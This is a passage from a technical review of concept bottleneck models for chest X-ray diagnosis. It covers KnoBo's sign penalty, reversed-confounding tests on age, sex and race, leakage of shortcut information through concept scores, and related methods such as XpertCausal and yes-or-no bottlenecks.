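The team kept the 150 questions whose detectors were most accurate and used the same list for every X-ray task, so no confounded dataset could influence which concepts the model had. Each question also links to the passage it came from, which lets a doctor check the source.

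The filters let through some unsuitable questions. Two medical students rated 30 of the PubMed questions on a scale from 1 to 4. The questions averaged 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis but only 2.77 for whether they could be answered from the image. For example, answering "Can worsening consolidation be observed?" requires an earlier X-ray for comparison. The ban on disease names also misses some rewordings. One question for atelectasis is "Is there lung collapse?", which is close to asking for the diagnosis itself.

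### Training the detectors on radiologists' reports

The detectors use features from a vision-language model that the team tuned on 243,334 MIMIC-CXR images. GPT-4 had first reduced the accompanying reports to short phrases such as "low lung volumes".

For each question, the team picked the 1,000 reports most similar to it in wording and another 1,000 at random. Flan-T5, a smaller language model, labelled each report. It did so by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word after a prompt asking whether the report contained the finding. The team then fitted a logistic regression to the matching images:

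*g*(*x*) = σ(*x*·*w*)

Here *x* is the list of image features, *w* is the detector's own list of weights, and σ converts the sum into a probability. With 150 detectors, each X-ray becomes a list of 150 probabilities.

The label-free bottlenecks of Oikarinen and colleagues learn from the task's own images. KnoBo's detectors learn from MIMIC-CXR instead, so a task dataset in which all the sick patients are old and all the healthy ones are young cannot bias them. They can still pick up any links between age and findings among the patients in MIMIC-CXR.

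The procedure also needs few resources. With 100 reports per concept instead of 2,000, the average of matching and reversed accuracy over five confounded datasets fell only from 74.3% to 72.5%. Labeling the reports with GPT-4 instead of Flan-T5 brought no improvement, and reversed accuracy was two points lower.

### The sign penalty

The final layer is a weighted sum of the 150 probabilities for each class. Before training it, the team had a language model state, for every pair of concept and class, whether the concept should count for the class (+1) or against it (−1). Training then minimises the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty:

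*L*<sub>prior</sub> = (1 / (*N* × *N*<sub>C</sub>)) × Σ |tanh(*w*) − *s*|

*N* is the number of classes, *N*<sub>C</sub> the number of concepts, *w* a weight and *s* its expected sign. The sum runs over all the weights. Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so that *w* and *s* are on the same scale.

The weight of the concept "Is there ground-glass opacity?" for the class "has findings", for example, has an expected sign of +1. With two classes and 150 concepts, there are 300 weights.

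| Weight *w* | tanh(*w*) | Distance from +1 | Contribution to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.76 | 1.76 | 0.0059 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0033 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.0008 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |

Moving the weight from −1 to 1 lowers the penalty by only about 0.005. If training starts with a probability of 50% for every patient, and a concept's average score differs by 0.2 between sick and healthy patients, the cross-entropy's initial gradient on that concept's weight is about 15 times the largest gradient the penalty can produce. The penalty matters more for concepts whose scores barely differ between the classes. It also matters more when many combinations of weights fit the training data about equally well, which is probably common with 150 overlapping concepts.

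How well the penalty protects against age depends on the direction of the confounding, because the penalty can block only the uses of age that give a concept the medically wrong sign. Suppose the detector for an enlarged heart gives higher scores to older people. If the healthy training patients are old and the sick ones young, the data favour a negative weight from enlarged heart to "has findings", and the penalty resists it. If the sick patients are the old ones, the data favour a positive weight, which a doctor would also expect, so the penalty reinforces the shortcut.

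The expected signs also cannot be zero, so every concept must count for or against every class, even concepts unrelated to the task.

### Results on five confounded datasets

Yang and colleagues tested KnoBo on five confounded X-ray datasets built from NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert. In the age and race datasets, the task is to separate X-rays with findings from those without. In the sex, position and source collection datasets, it is to separate atelectasis from effusion. Young patients are 30 or under, and old patients are 60 or over. In the training data, each group has only one of the two labels.

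Three of the rival methods need a word of explanation.

- The *bottleneck with bypass* is the hybrid post-hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, with KnoBo's list of concepts.
- *LaBo* asks GPT-4 for candidate concepts, then selects the subset that works best on the training data. It scores concepts by their similarity to the image.
- *LSL*, or language-shaped learning, retrains the image network on the same concept labels as KnoBo's detectors, then fits an ordinary linear probe. It has no bottleneck.

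Each cell gives matching accuracy, then reversed accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Sex | Age | Position | Race | Source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, fully trained | 97.0 / 30.9 | 97.4 / 3.2 | 99.7 / 2.7 | 89.4 / 48.2 | 99.9 / 0.1 | 96.7 / 17.0 |
| DenseNet, fully trained | 91.4 / 32.1 | 90.6 / 15.6 | 99.3 / 1.0 | 85.0 / 55.4 | 99.9 / 0.2 | 93.2 / 20.9 |
| Linear probe | 94.2 / 46.7 | 95.0 / 11.4 | 99.3 / 17.0 | 87.8 / 71.4 | 99.6 / 6.8 | 95.2 / 30.7 |
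| Bottleneck with bypass | 94.2 / 45.6 | 95.0 / 10.8 | 99.3 / 17.0 | 88.0 / 71.4 | 99.6 / 8.2 | 95.2 / 30.6 |
| LaBo | 91.4 / 51.3 | 92.8 / 14.4 | 98.0 / 24.3 | 86.8 / 69.2 | 98.4 / 14.9 | 93.5 / 34.8 |
| LSL | 84.0 / 74.3 | 79.8 / 53.8 | 95.3 / 39.0 | 80.4 / 76.4 | 95.0 / 31.8 | 86.9 / 55.1 |
| KnoBo | 88.6 / 78.6 | 88.8 / 38.8 | 95.7 / 45.3 | 84.0 / 79.0 | 91.6 / 52.3 | 89.7 / 58.8 |

The matching figures may slightly overstate performance, because the team used the same images to choose the best version of each model during training. The choice was otherwise fair, since a developer who didn't know about the shortcut would also have made it without looking at the reversed test.

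On average, KnoBo raised reversed accuracy from the vision transformer's 17.0% to 58.8%, but lowered accuracy on the matching test by seven points. The bottleneck with bypass was within two points of the linear probe everywhere, so the concepts made almost no difference once the model had another route from image to label.

The results behind the average differ widely between shortcuts. KnoBo clearly beat guessing on two of them, sex and race, but the linear probe had already reached 71.4% on race. KnoBo's scores for source collection (52.3% of 1,000 images) and position (45.3% of 300) could easily be due to chance.

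On the reversed age test, KnoBo classified 194 of 500 images correctly. Random guessing would get about 250 right and would very rarely fall 56 short of that. So KnoBo still relied on age more than on disease, although far less than the vision transformer, which got 16 right. Yan and colleagues' simpler method scored 50.7% on its own reversed age test, but that test used different images and different age limits, so the two results can't be used to rank the methods. Yang and colleagues also object that the earlier method lost too much accuracy on matching data.

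### Which parts of KnoBo help

Yang and colleagues removed the components one at a time to find out what each contributes. The figures are averages over the five X-ray datasets.

| Version | Matching | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Full KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 |
| Similarity scores instead of trained detectors | 87.8 | 51.5 |
| No sign penalty | 91.6 | 48.1 |

Removing the sign penalty lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on the reversed tests and raised it by 1.9 on the matching ones, as one would expect if the penalty stops the final layer from exploiting any correlation in the training data. Replacing the trained detectors with the vision-language model's similarity scores lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on the reversed tests and also lowered it on the matching ones. The detectors therefore seem to recognise the findings better, as well as resisting the shortcut.

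These averages don't show how much the sign penalty helped on age. It may have helped little if the sick training patients were old.

The source of the concepts mattered less. The team repeated the experiment with questions from other documents and with questions that GPT-4 wrote without any documents. PubMed had the highest average of matching and reversed accuracy, at 74.3%, followed by StatPearls, a medical reference for clinicians (73.4%), GPT-4 alone (72.9%), Wikipedia (72.8%) and medical textbooks (72.0%). Searching PubMed's 5.5 million articles gained 1.4 points over asking GPT-4. These averages cover five datasets and two kinds of test, so they could hide a larger effect on age. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the choice of phrases changed reversed age accuracy by up to 12 points.

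On this evidence, most of the useful medical knowledge comes from the radiologists' reports used to train the detectors and from the expected signs, while the literature search adds little.

### The same concept labels without a bottleneck

LSL complicates the case for KnoBo. It does not have to base its diagnosis on named findings, yet it averaged 55.1% on the reversed tests, compared with 30.7% for a linear probe on the same network before the extra training. On age it reached 53.8%, 15 points higher than KnoBo.

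LSL's training takes an image, a concept and a label *y*, which is 1 if the report implies the concept and 0 if not. With *s* as the similarity between image and concept, the loss is

*y* × max(0, 0.6 − *s*) + (1 − *y*) × *s*

Training moves an image that shows the finding towards the phrase until their similarity reaches 0.6, and moves an image without the finding away. After 20 passes through the data, the image features are reorganised around clinical findings and presumably reflect signs of age less.

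Part of KnoBo's benefit may therefore come from the concept labels, regardless of how the model uses them. Three comparisons in the published results suggest this.

- KnoBo's lead over LSL comes entirely from the source-collection dataset, where it scored 52.3% against 31.8%. Over the other four, LSL averaged 60.9% and KnoBo 60.4%.
- Without the sign penalty, KnoBo averaged 48.1% on the reversed tests, seven points less than LSL.
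- Some concepts nearly restate the diagnosis. A detector for "lung collapse" is close to an atelectasis classifier trained at a different hospital, and any method that uses its labels gets the benefit of that outside data.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because LSL retrains the whole image network while KnoBo fits simple detectors to frozen features. Testing a bottleneck with a sign penalty on top of LSL's features would show what the bottleneck adds, but the paper does not report this test.

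LSL did worse on the matching age test, though, scoring 79.8%, nine points below KnoBo. A rough calculation helps separate weak diagnosis from reliance on age. It assumes that the evidence for the correct label has strength *d* + *a* when age and disease point the same way and *d* − *a* when they point opposite ways, that normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added, and that the model is right whenever the total is above zero. Matching accuracy is then Φ(*d* + *a*) and reversed accuracy is Φ(*d* − *a*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for *d* and *a* with the published age scores gives the following.

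| Method | Effect of disease, *d* | Effect of age, *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, fully trained | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| Linear probe | 0.22 | 1.43 |
| KnoBo | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| LSL | 0.47 | 0.37 |

On these assumptions, KnoBo and LSL detect disease equally well, but LSL relies on age half as much, so KnoBo's higher matching score comes from the shortcut. If age had no effect, both would be correct about 68% of the time. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, so the exact values mean little, but the order of the methods fits the raw numbers.

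### Links drawn by a radiologist

KnoBo gets its expected signs from a language model and learns from the data how much each concept counts. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) gives a human expert more control. In its model, XpertCausal, a radiologist decides which findings are connected to which diseases.

XpertCausal has 11 concepts and six labels: pneumonia, pleural effusion, cardiac failure, pneumothorax, suspected cancer, and no relevant finding. The radiologist marked the link between each concept and each label as strong, weak or absent. An enlarged heart, for example, has a strong link to cardiac failure and no link to any other label. Opacities have weak links to cancer, pneumonia and cardiac failure. Training can adjust the strength of a link but cannot create one that the radiologist left out.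 Unlike KnoBo's signs, this scheme can specify that a concept has no bearing on a label. Even if all the pneumonia patients in a training set were old and had enlarged hearts, XpertCausal could not learn to treat an enlarged heart as evidence of pneumonia.

The links also run in the opposite direction from those in an ordinary bottleneck. Diseases produce findings, and the model works backwards from the findings to the diseases. The first step uses a formula called *noisy-OR*, which treats each disease as an independent chance of producing the finding:

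P(finding | diseases) = 1 − (1 − λ) × Π(1 − η)

The product runs over the diseases that are present. η is the strength of each disease's link to the finding, and λ is the chance that the finding appears for some other reason.

Suppose that λ is 0.05 for opacities, with a link strength of 0.3 for pneumonia and 0.2 for cardiac failure. (These values are invented.) The chance of opacities is then

- 0.05 with neither disease,
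- 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.335 with pneumonia alone,
- 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24 with cardiac failure alone,
- 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.468 with both.

Bayes' rule turns these into a diagnosis. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with opacities and no cardiac failure has a 43% chance of pneumonia. If the patient is known to have cardiac failure, the chance drops to 18% because that already accounts for the opacities, much as a doctor would reason. With only six labels, XpertCausal can do this calculation for every possible combination of diseases.

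Rafferty and colleagues trained and tested the bottleneck with added medical knowledge on 40,083 MIMIC-CXR images and their reports. They compared it with a version that learns all the links from data, an earlier bottleneck called XpertXAI, and an ordinary network. All three bottlenecks used the same concept detector. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities of disease and how often the disease was present.

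| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| XpertCausal, radiologist's links | 0.797 | 0.008 |
| Same model, learned links | 0.763 | 0.010 |
| XpertXAI | 0.736 | 0.025 |
| Ordinary network (InceptionV3) | 0.683 | 0.038 |

Measured against learned links, the radiologist's contribution is 0.034 in AUROC. Without the radiologist's guidance, the model learned some implausible links. It linked pneumothorax to the concept "unremarkable" with a strength of 0.46, although a collapsed lung is an abnormal finding, and it learned similar links for suspected cancer (0.34) and cardiac failure (0.28). One possible reason is that the team took its concept labels from phrases in radiologists' reports, and a report that notes a pneumothorax may well also describe the heart as unremarkable.

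The disease labels came from the same reports as the concept labels, by the same method, so the training labels for a concept and a disease can depend on the same sentence. This may explain some of the bottlenecks' advantage over the ordinary network.

None of this tests resistance to shortcuts. Rafferty and colleagues split one hospital's images into training, validation and test sets, so theirs is a matching test. They left testing at other hospitals to future work and ran no reversed test for age, sex or any other attribute. A single radiologist drew up both the concepts and the connections. Forbidding implausible links should help with some shortcuts, but it doesn't stop a detector from scoring "opacities" higher in older patients.

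### When added knowledge doesn't help

Evidence from other kinds of medical images suggests some caution. Pang and colleagues reported that adding clinical knowledge improved their method's accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, rebuilt the method and tested it with and without that knowledge on images from new sources. The knowledge improved accuracy by two to three points in two of six comparisons and changed it by less than a point in two others. In the remaining two, it lowered accuracy, from 65.7% to 62.1% on skin images and from 37.4% to 16.7% on one set of blood-cell images.

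These tests changed the skin tones, stains and microscopes but did not reverse a shortcut. The blood-cell images show how adding medical knowledge can backfire. Cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, looked mostly blue in the training images and pink in the new ones. A model that relies on cytoplasm colour will make mistakes when the stain changes, even if colour is a valid clinical sign.

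He and colleagues propose a repair that needs no retraining. They compare each concept's scores on the original images with its scores on a few labelled images from the new source. If a concept has become unstable for more than half the classes, they set its score to zero. If it has become unstable for fewer classes and normally helps to identify a class, they double its score. With four images per class, this raised the worst blood-cell result from 16.7% to 39.1%.

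*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, whose digit experiment exposed a weak detector, first uses an algorithm to find statistical links among the concepts. When the data don't determine a link's direction, a language model uses retrieved documents to either assign one or delete the link as spurious. It answers each question ten times, and the method keeps the most frequent answer. In another matching test, on X-rays with and without pneumothorax, the resulting model was 80.5% accurate, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary bottleneck and 80.0% for an ordinary network. The model also recalculates its weights from each patient's image, so age can affect the prediction without passing through the concept scores.

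*Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026) trains an image network to match enriched reports while predicting both the concepts and the disease from the same features. The disease predictor works directly on those features during training, so a confounded dataset could still shape the features.

No successor seems to have repeated KnoBo's reversed age test on chest X-rays. The closest recent result comes from *MIMM-X* (2025), which has no bottleneck and separates the features for disease from those for known attributes. It reached 70.4% on a reversed CheXpert test for effusion in which both sex and age had been shortcuts. Rebalancing also worked well in that experiment, so the training data must have included some patients who contradicted the shortcuts, whereas KnoBo's had none.

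## The case that shortcuts pass through the concept scores

KnoBo's final layer received only 150 probabilities, one for each clinical question, yet the model classified 38.8% of patients correctly on the reversed age test. Those probabilities must therefore have contained information about patients' ages. The same problem appeared when Yan and colleagues computed their concept scores with CLIP or MedCLIP instead of BioViL. On this view, a bottleneck can move a shortcut into the concept scores without removing it.

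Age can enter the scores in three ways, which need different remedies.

- *Leakage.* A graded score for haze still varies among patients who have no haze, and that variation can follow age.
- *A shortcut in the detector.* The network that produces the scores may have learned earlier, from other data, to recognise a finding by something that accompanies it, such as a collapsed lung by its chest drain.
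- *A finding that tracks age.* The detector may be right that a patient has an enlarged heart or a calcified aorta, but both are more common in older people.

### Information in scores for absent concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with concepts that were never present. They removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digit images, then trained a detector to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the correct answer was "no" for every image. A second network then predicted from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. Without leakage it should have been right half the time, but its accuracy was 69%.

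This works because a detector's score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so images that are all clearly "no" still get different scores. The score for "four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and position along that direction is enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy.

The concepts don't have to mean anything. In another experiment, the team used random boundaries through the space of images as concepts. The table shows how accurately a network could tell odd numbers from even ones using these concepts. In the yes-or-no column, the network received the side of each boundary that the image was actually on, and in the graded column it received a detector's probabilities.

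| Random concepts | Yes-or-no values | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A classifier using graded scores for 100 meaningless concepts came fairly close to the 99% accuracy that a similar network reached from the pixels. A bottleneck's high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its named findings explain the diagnosis.

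In both experiments, the detector was trained before the final network, as in KnoBo. Joint training further encourages leakage, because the detector can lower the diagnosis loss by encoding other useful information in its scores. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on the task of predicting whether at least two of three hidden numbers were positive. The bottleneck had concepts for the signs of only two of the numbers. Those two signs determine the answer half the time and leave even odds otherwise, so a model given only those signs can't exceed 75% accuracy. The jointly trained bottleneck exceeded 90%. Each of its two scores also predicted the third sign with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the three signs were independent.

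Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same effect on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used. They trained bottlenecks with one of the ten findings and compared them with a model that received a radiologist's true grade for that finding. The table gives the typical error in grade points.

| Input to the final layer | One finding | All ten findings |
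|---|---|---|
| True grades | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

The jointly trained model did almost as well with one finding as with ten, so its single score must have carried much more information than the finding itself. The sequentially trained model leaked far less. Its error was usually slightly lower than the error from predicting with the true grades for the same finding, and never higher.

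### How small shifts add up

Yan et al. and Yang et al. fix the concept scores in their chest X-ray bottlenecks before training the final layer, so the diagnosis loss cannot push age information into the scores. But a small, accidental effect of age on each score can still be enough for the final layer to use age as a shortcut.

Suppose half the patients are young and half are old, and that each of *k* concept scores is 0.2 standard deviations higher on average in the old group. A single score is nearly useless for telling the groups apart, because the best cut-off is right only 54% of the time. Now add up the *k* scores. The gap between the group averages grows to 0.2*k*. If the scores are independent within each group, the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √*k*. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the share of patients that the sum places in the right age group is

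accuracy = Φ(0.2*k* / 2√*k*) = Φ(0.1√*k*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives about 64% for 12 concepts and 89% for KnoBo's 150.

Real concept scores are not independent. A patient with fluid around the lung often has an enlarged heart too, so those scores rise and fall together. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ and age raises all of them equally, the accuracy becomes

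Φ(0.1√(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)))

Adding more concepts then soon stops helping, because the scores share much of their noise. But more concepts can keep helping if age raises half of the scores and lowers the other half, because a weighted sum can then subtract one half from the other, which cancels the shared noise and keeps the effect of age.

| Scores | 12 concepts | 150 concepts |
|---|---|---|
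| Independent | 64% | 89% |
| Correlation 0.1, age raises all of them | 59% | 62% |
| Correlation 0.3, age raises all of them | 57% | 57% |
| Correlation 0.3, age raises half and lowers half | 66% | 93% |

The 0.2 is an assumption, but it seems realistic given Brown and colleagues' networks. On ordinary NIH-CXR14 data, age changed the odds of a positive prediction by roughly 11% to 22% per decade. If the scores within each class follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a normal one, this change equals a shift of 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations over 40 years.

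The calculation gives the amount of age information available to the final layer. The layer learns to use that information only if doing so lowers the loss, as it does when all the sick patients are old.

### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower a model's accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. Researchers have therefore devised separate measures. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label that the graded scores *ĉ* add to the yes-or-no values *c*:

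*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is the remaining uncertainty about the label. If the yes-or-no values leave a diagnosis uncertain but the graded scores determine it, the difference in uncertainty is leakage.

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measure leakage one concept at a time in *CBM-Bench*. They calculate what share of the uncertainty about the label each predicted score removes, subtract the share that the true concept removes, count negative results as zero, and average over the concepts. The 2025 paper on foundation models instead starts with the concepts least related to the label. Its LEAK score is above zero if the learned scores predict the label better than the true concepts do.

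Measuring leakage one concept at a time and averaging the results can miss age information that is spread across many concepts. Suppose all the sick patients in a dataset are old and all the healthy ones are young. If the score for a finding unrelated to the disease is 0.2 standard deviations higher in old patients, it removes only about 0.7% of the uncertainty about the label. With 150 independent scores of this kind, the average is still only 0.007, but together they predict the label with 89% accuracy.

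*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests all the scores together by training bottlenecks with shuffled concept labels. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than guessing. On two collections of everyday photographs, the accuracy of a bottleneck with yes-or-no scores fell to about chance, but a label-free bottleneck remained almost as accurate as with the correct labels. Giving the label-free model the true concepts sharply lowered its accuracy, so it had been relying on something else in its scores.

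These measures all require concept labels, which few chest X-ray collections have. They also cannot distinguish age from a real sign of disease that isn't among the named concepts, because both add information about the disease label.

### Yes-or-no scores and their cost

The most direct remedy is to pass only "yes" or "no" to the final layer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts carried no information about the label. Graded scores still gave high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage, while yes-or-no scores lowered accuracy to about 0.5, as expected with uninformative concepts.

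Yes-or-no scores can still carry information about age if the final layer is trained on the detector's answers. If the average score for each finding differs by 0.2 standard deviations between young and old patients, and the cut-off lies midway between the two averages, 46% of young patients and 54% of old patients get a "yes". With 150 independent findings, counting the "yes" answers identifies the age group with 84% accuracy, compared with 89% for graded scores. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also notes that yes-or-no scores can leak information through irrelevant concepts.

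Independent training protects better because the final layer is never trained on the detector's outputs. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that independent training lowers performance because the two parts cannot exchange information during training.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) measured this tradeoff on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. The table's middle column gives the share of birds for which the model got every concept right, and λ is the weight on the concept loss.

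| Scores and training | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Graded, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Graded, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Graded, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Graded, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Yes-or-no | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Yes-or-no, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ at 0.01, the model named 82% of the species correctly but got the full list of concepts right for only one bird in a thousand. The model with yes-or-no scores was about three points less accurate than the best model with graded scores. It did better than the graded models trained independently or sequentially, but those had a simpler final layer, so the type of score may not explain all of the difference.

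The *autoregressive* version recovered most of the three points. It predicts the concepts in sequence, using its earlier predictions, so it can learn, for instance, that an animal with fur is unlikely to have scales. Each training pass took about 1.6 times as long on the bird photographs and more than six times as long on a second task with hospital records.

A yes-or-no model of this kind can still pass on a detector's error. Havasi and colleagues draw 200 sets of yes-or-no values from the detector's probabilities and average the resulting predictions. Suppose the final layer gives a 0.8 probability of disease with haze and 0.1 without. If a patient's age raises the detector's probability of haze from 0.2 to 0.3, the average prediction rises from 0.24 to 0.31. The detector's bias reaches the diagnosis even though the final layer has not learned to detect age.

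Yes-or-no scores reduce performance much more when the concept list is incomplete. Alshami and colleagues compared three models that use yes-or-no scores with three that use graded scores, on images of birds and on two collections of photographs with labelled object parts.

| Dataset | Yes-or-no scores | Graded scores | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
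| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

PartImageNet has 40 concepts for 158 classes, and a model given the true concepts reached only about 12% accuracy. Most of the graded models' accuracy therefore came from information that the named concepts do not contain. On a confounded X-ray dataset, that information would include age.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents another remedy, which keeps graded scores but penalises a score for containing anything beyond its own concept. In tests by Alshami and colleagues, a model of this type classified 74% of the birds correctly, slightly more than any other bottleneck model. But only 72% of its concept predictions were right, compared with 95% to 96% for the others. The graded models as a group also still leaked more than the yes-or-no ones.

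### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete and that a useful model needs some leakage to make up for this. With 22 concepts for the birds, an independently trained bottleneck classified species with 47.6% accuracy. A version with 500 extra, unnamed scores reached 73.3% and detected the named concepts almost as well.

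The extra scores could have made the named concepts irrelevant. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a loss that penalizes the model for predicting the wrong species when the true concepts replace its own concept scores. With this loss, the model's five largest weights for each species had an average of 4.3 concepts in common with the five largest in the bottleneck without extra scores. The overlap was 4.5 between two bottlenecks without extra scores that had different random starts, and only 2.0 when the model with extra scores was trained without the added loss.

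This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to stop a model from using its concepts, but it is less reassuring about shortcuts. Under Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, leakage is *benign* only if the unnamed part of the scores holds nearly all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. In a training set where every sick patient is old, that information includes age, so a model that met the definition perfectly would also have learned the shortcut. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about shortcuts are legitimate and does not try to rebut them, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

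### Fewer concepts

Under the independence assumption, fewer concepts give the final layer less information about age. Cutting KnoBo's list from 150 concepts to 12 would reduce the accuracy of predicting age using the scores from 89% to 64%. If the scores are correlated and all rise with age, the accuracy would fall much less.

A shorter list of concepts also leaves out signs of disease. Espinosa Zarlenga found that missing concepts hurt performance most in bottlenecks that limit leakage, so combining a short list with yes-or-no scores, which limit leakage, can reduce performance substantially.

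*ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that choosing concepts carefully can avoid most of the loss in accuracy. The method starts with a large pool of unnamed patterns that a network has found in images, and an ordinary classifier that acts as a teacher. At each step, it finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from the teacher and adds the pattern that best explains the difference. People or software then name the chosen patterns. Across six image datasets, including one of skin lesions, and two text datasets, the bottlenecks stayed close to the teacher's accuracy with about a tenth as many concepts as earlier methods that also needed no concept labels.

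Choosing concepts from the patterns that best reproduce a teacher model's answers could backfire on confounded X-rays. A teacher trained on old sick patients and young healthy ones would diagnose largely by age, so those patterns would be the ones that carry information about age. A developer who wants to keep age out by using a short list of concepts would have to choose them without such a teacher, or train the teacher on balanced data.

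### Shortcuts from pretraining

Restricting the scores to "yes" or "no" doesn't help if the detector has learned the wrong visual cue for a finding. A detector that recognises a pneumothorax by the chest drain will output "yes" for a treated patient whose lung has re-expanded but whose drain is still in place, and it may miss an untreated collapse.

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* tested its models *zero-shot* and found that every one did better on images with drains. In zero-shot tests, the models match images to phrases without further training on the task, much as Yan and colleagues compute their concept scores. The better results on images with drains must therefore come from pretraining or from the images themselves, where collapsed lungs with drains may be easier to see.

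Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, looked for where such shortcuts arise inside MedCLIP. They froze its image encoder, a ResNet-50, and attached 17 linear probes, one after each of its 16 blocks and one at the end. Each probe predicted the disease from the features at its depth. They then measured each probe's confidence by how far its predicted probability was from 0.5.

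They based their interpretation on earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, in which noise spread over the whole image made networks confident in their early layers, while a small red square made them confident in later layers. A chest drain should therefore have its effect in later layers, like the square, and the noise pattern of a particular X-ray machine should have its effect in early layers, like the artificial noise.

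For pneumothorax on NIH-CXR14, the probes' confidence stayed low until block 13 and then rose, which fits the prediction for drains. But it rose both for patients with drains and for those without, so the late rise could also reflect the collapsed lung itself. Among patients without a pneumothorax, confidence was higher for those with a drain. Confidence is the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so that result alone doesn't show whether the drains caused false alarms.

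The drain labels add further doubt because another network generated them for patients without a pneumothorax, and three of the five "no drain" images the team inspected contained a drain. The probes were also trained on NIH labels, so they could have learned from that dataset to use drains even if MedCLIP had not learned to do so in pretraining.

The evidence on X-ray machines is weaker still. Pedersen and colleagues compared two manufacturers in PadChest, which each supplied about half the images. For an enlarged heart, the confidence curves showed no pattern typical of a shortcut. For pneumothorax, confidence rose early, at block 3, as expected for machine noise. One manufacturer accounted for 219 of the 248 training images with a pneumothorax, so the manufacturer predicted the disease. But the test set had only four positive images from the other manufacturer, whose X-rays also carried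 an "R" marker. They conclude that they cannot tell from the curves which kind of shortcut was involved.

These experiments make it plausible that vision-language models bring shortcuts into a bottleneck, but none of them measured age. The low reversed scores that Yan and colleagues obtained with CLIP and MedCLIP are more direct evidence that age is one of those shortcuts.

### Tying concepts to image regions

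Ordinary detectors are not limited to the part of the image where a finding appears, so they can use a drain or marker elsewhere. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for bird concepts and found that the score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, even with independent training.

Alshami and colleagues measured the share of a concept's supporting evidence that lay within the correct region. For birds, this share was between 26% and 40% with one common method of making the maps and between 53% and 68% with another. For the smaller object parts in Pascal-Part, it stayed below 10% with every method, although most of the models predicted at least 96% of the concepts correctly. Alshami and colleagues also tested the bird models on artificial images in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models recognised the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, which is worse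 than guessing. The models seem to have learned which attributes each species usually has, and to predict those once they recognise the species.

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025) build the regions into the model in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*. Existing programs find the concepts in an image and cut out the matching segments. The model then scores the concepts in each segment, and its output is a weighted sum over the segments, so a user can check how much each segment contributed.

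They tested it on Waterbirds, where most water birds in the training set appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. The model's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background was 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for the best earlier bottleneck. Some training methods that don't use concepts did better on this measure. On CIFAR-100, a set of ordinary photographs, the model was the most accurate bottleneck, at 85.3%.

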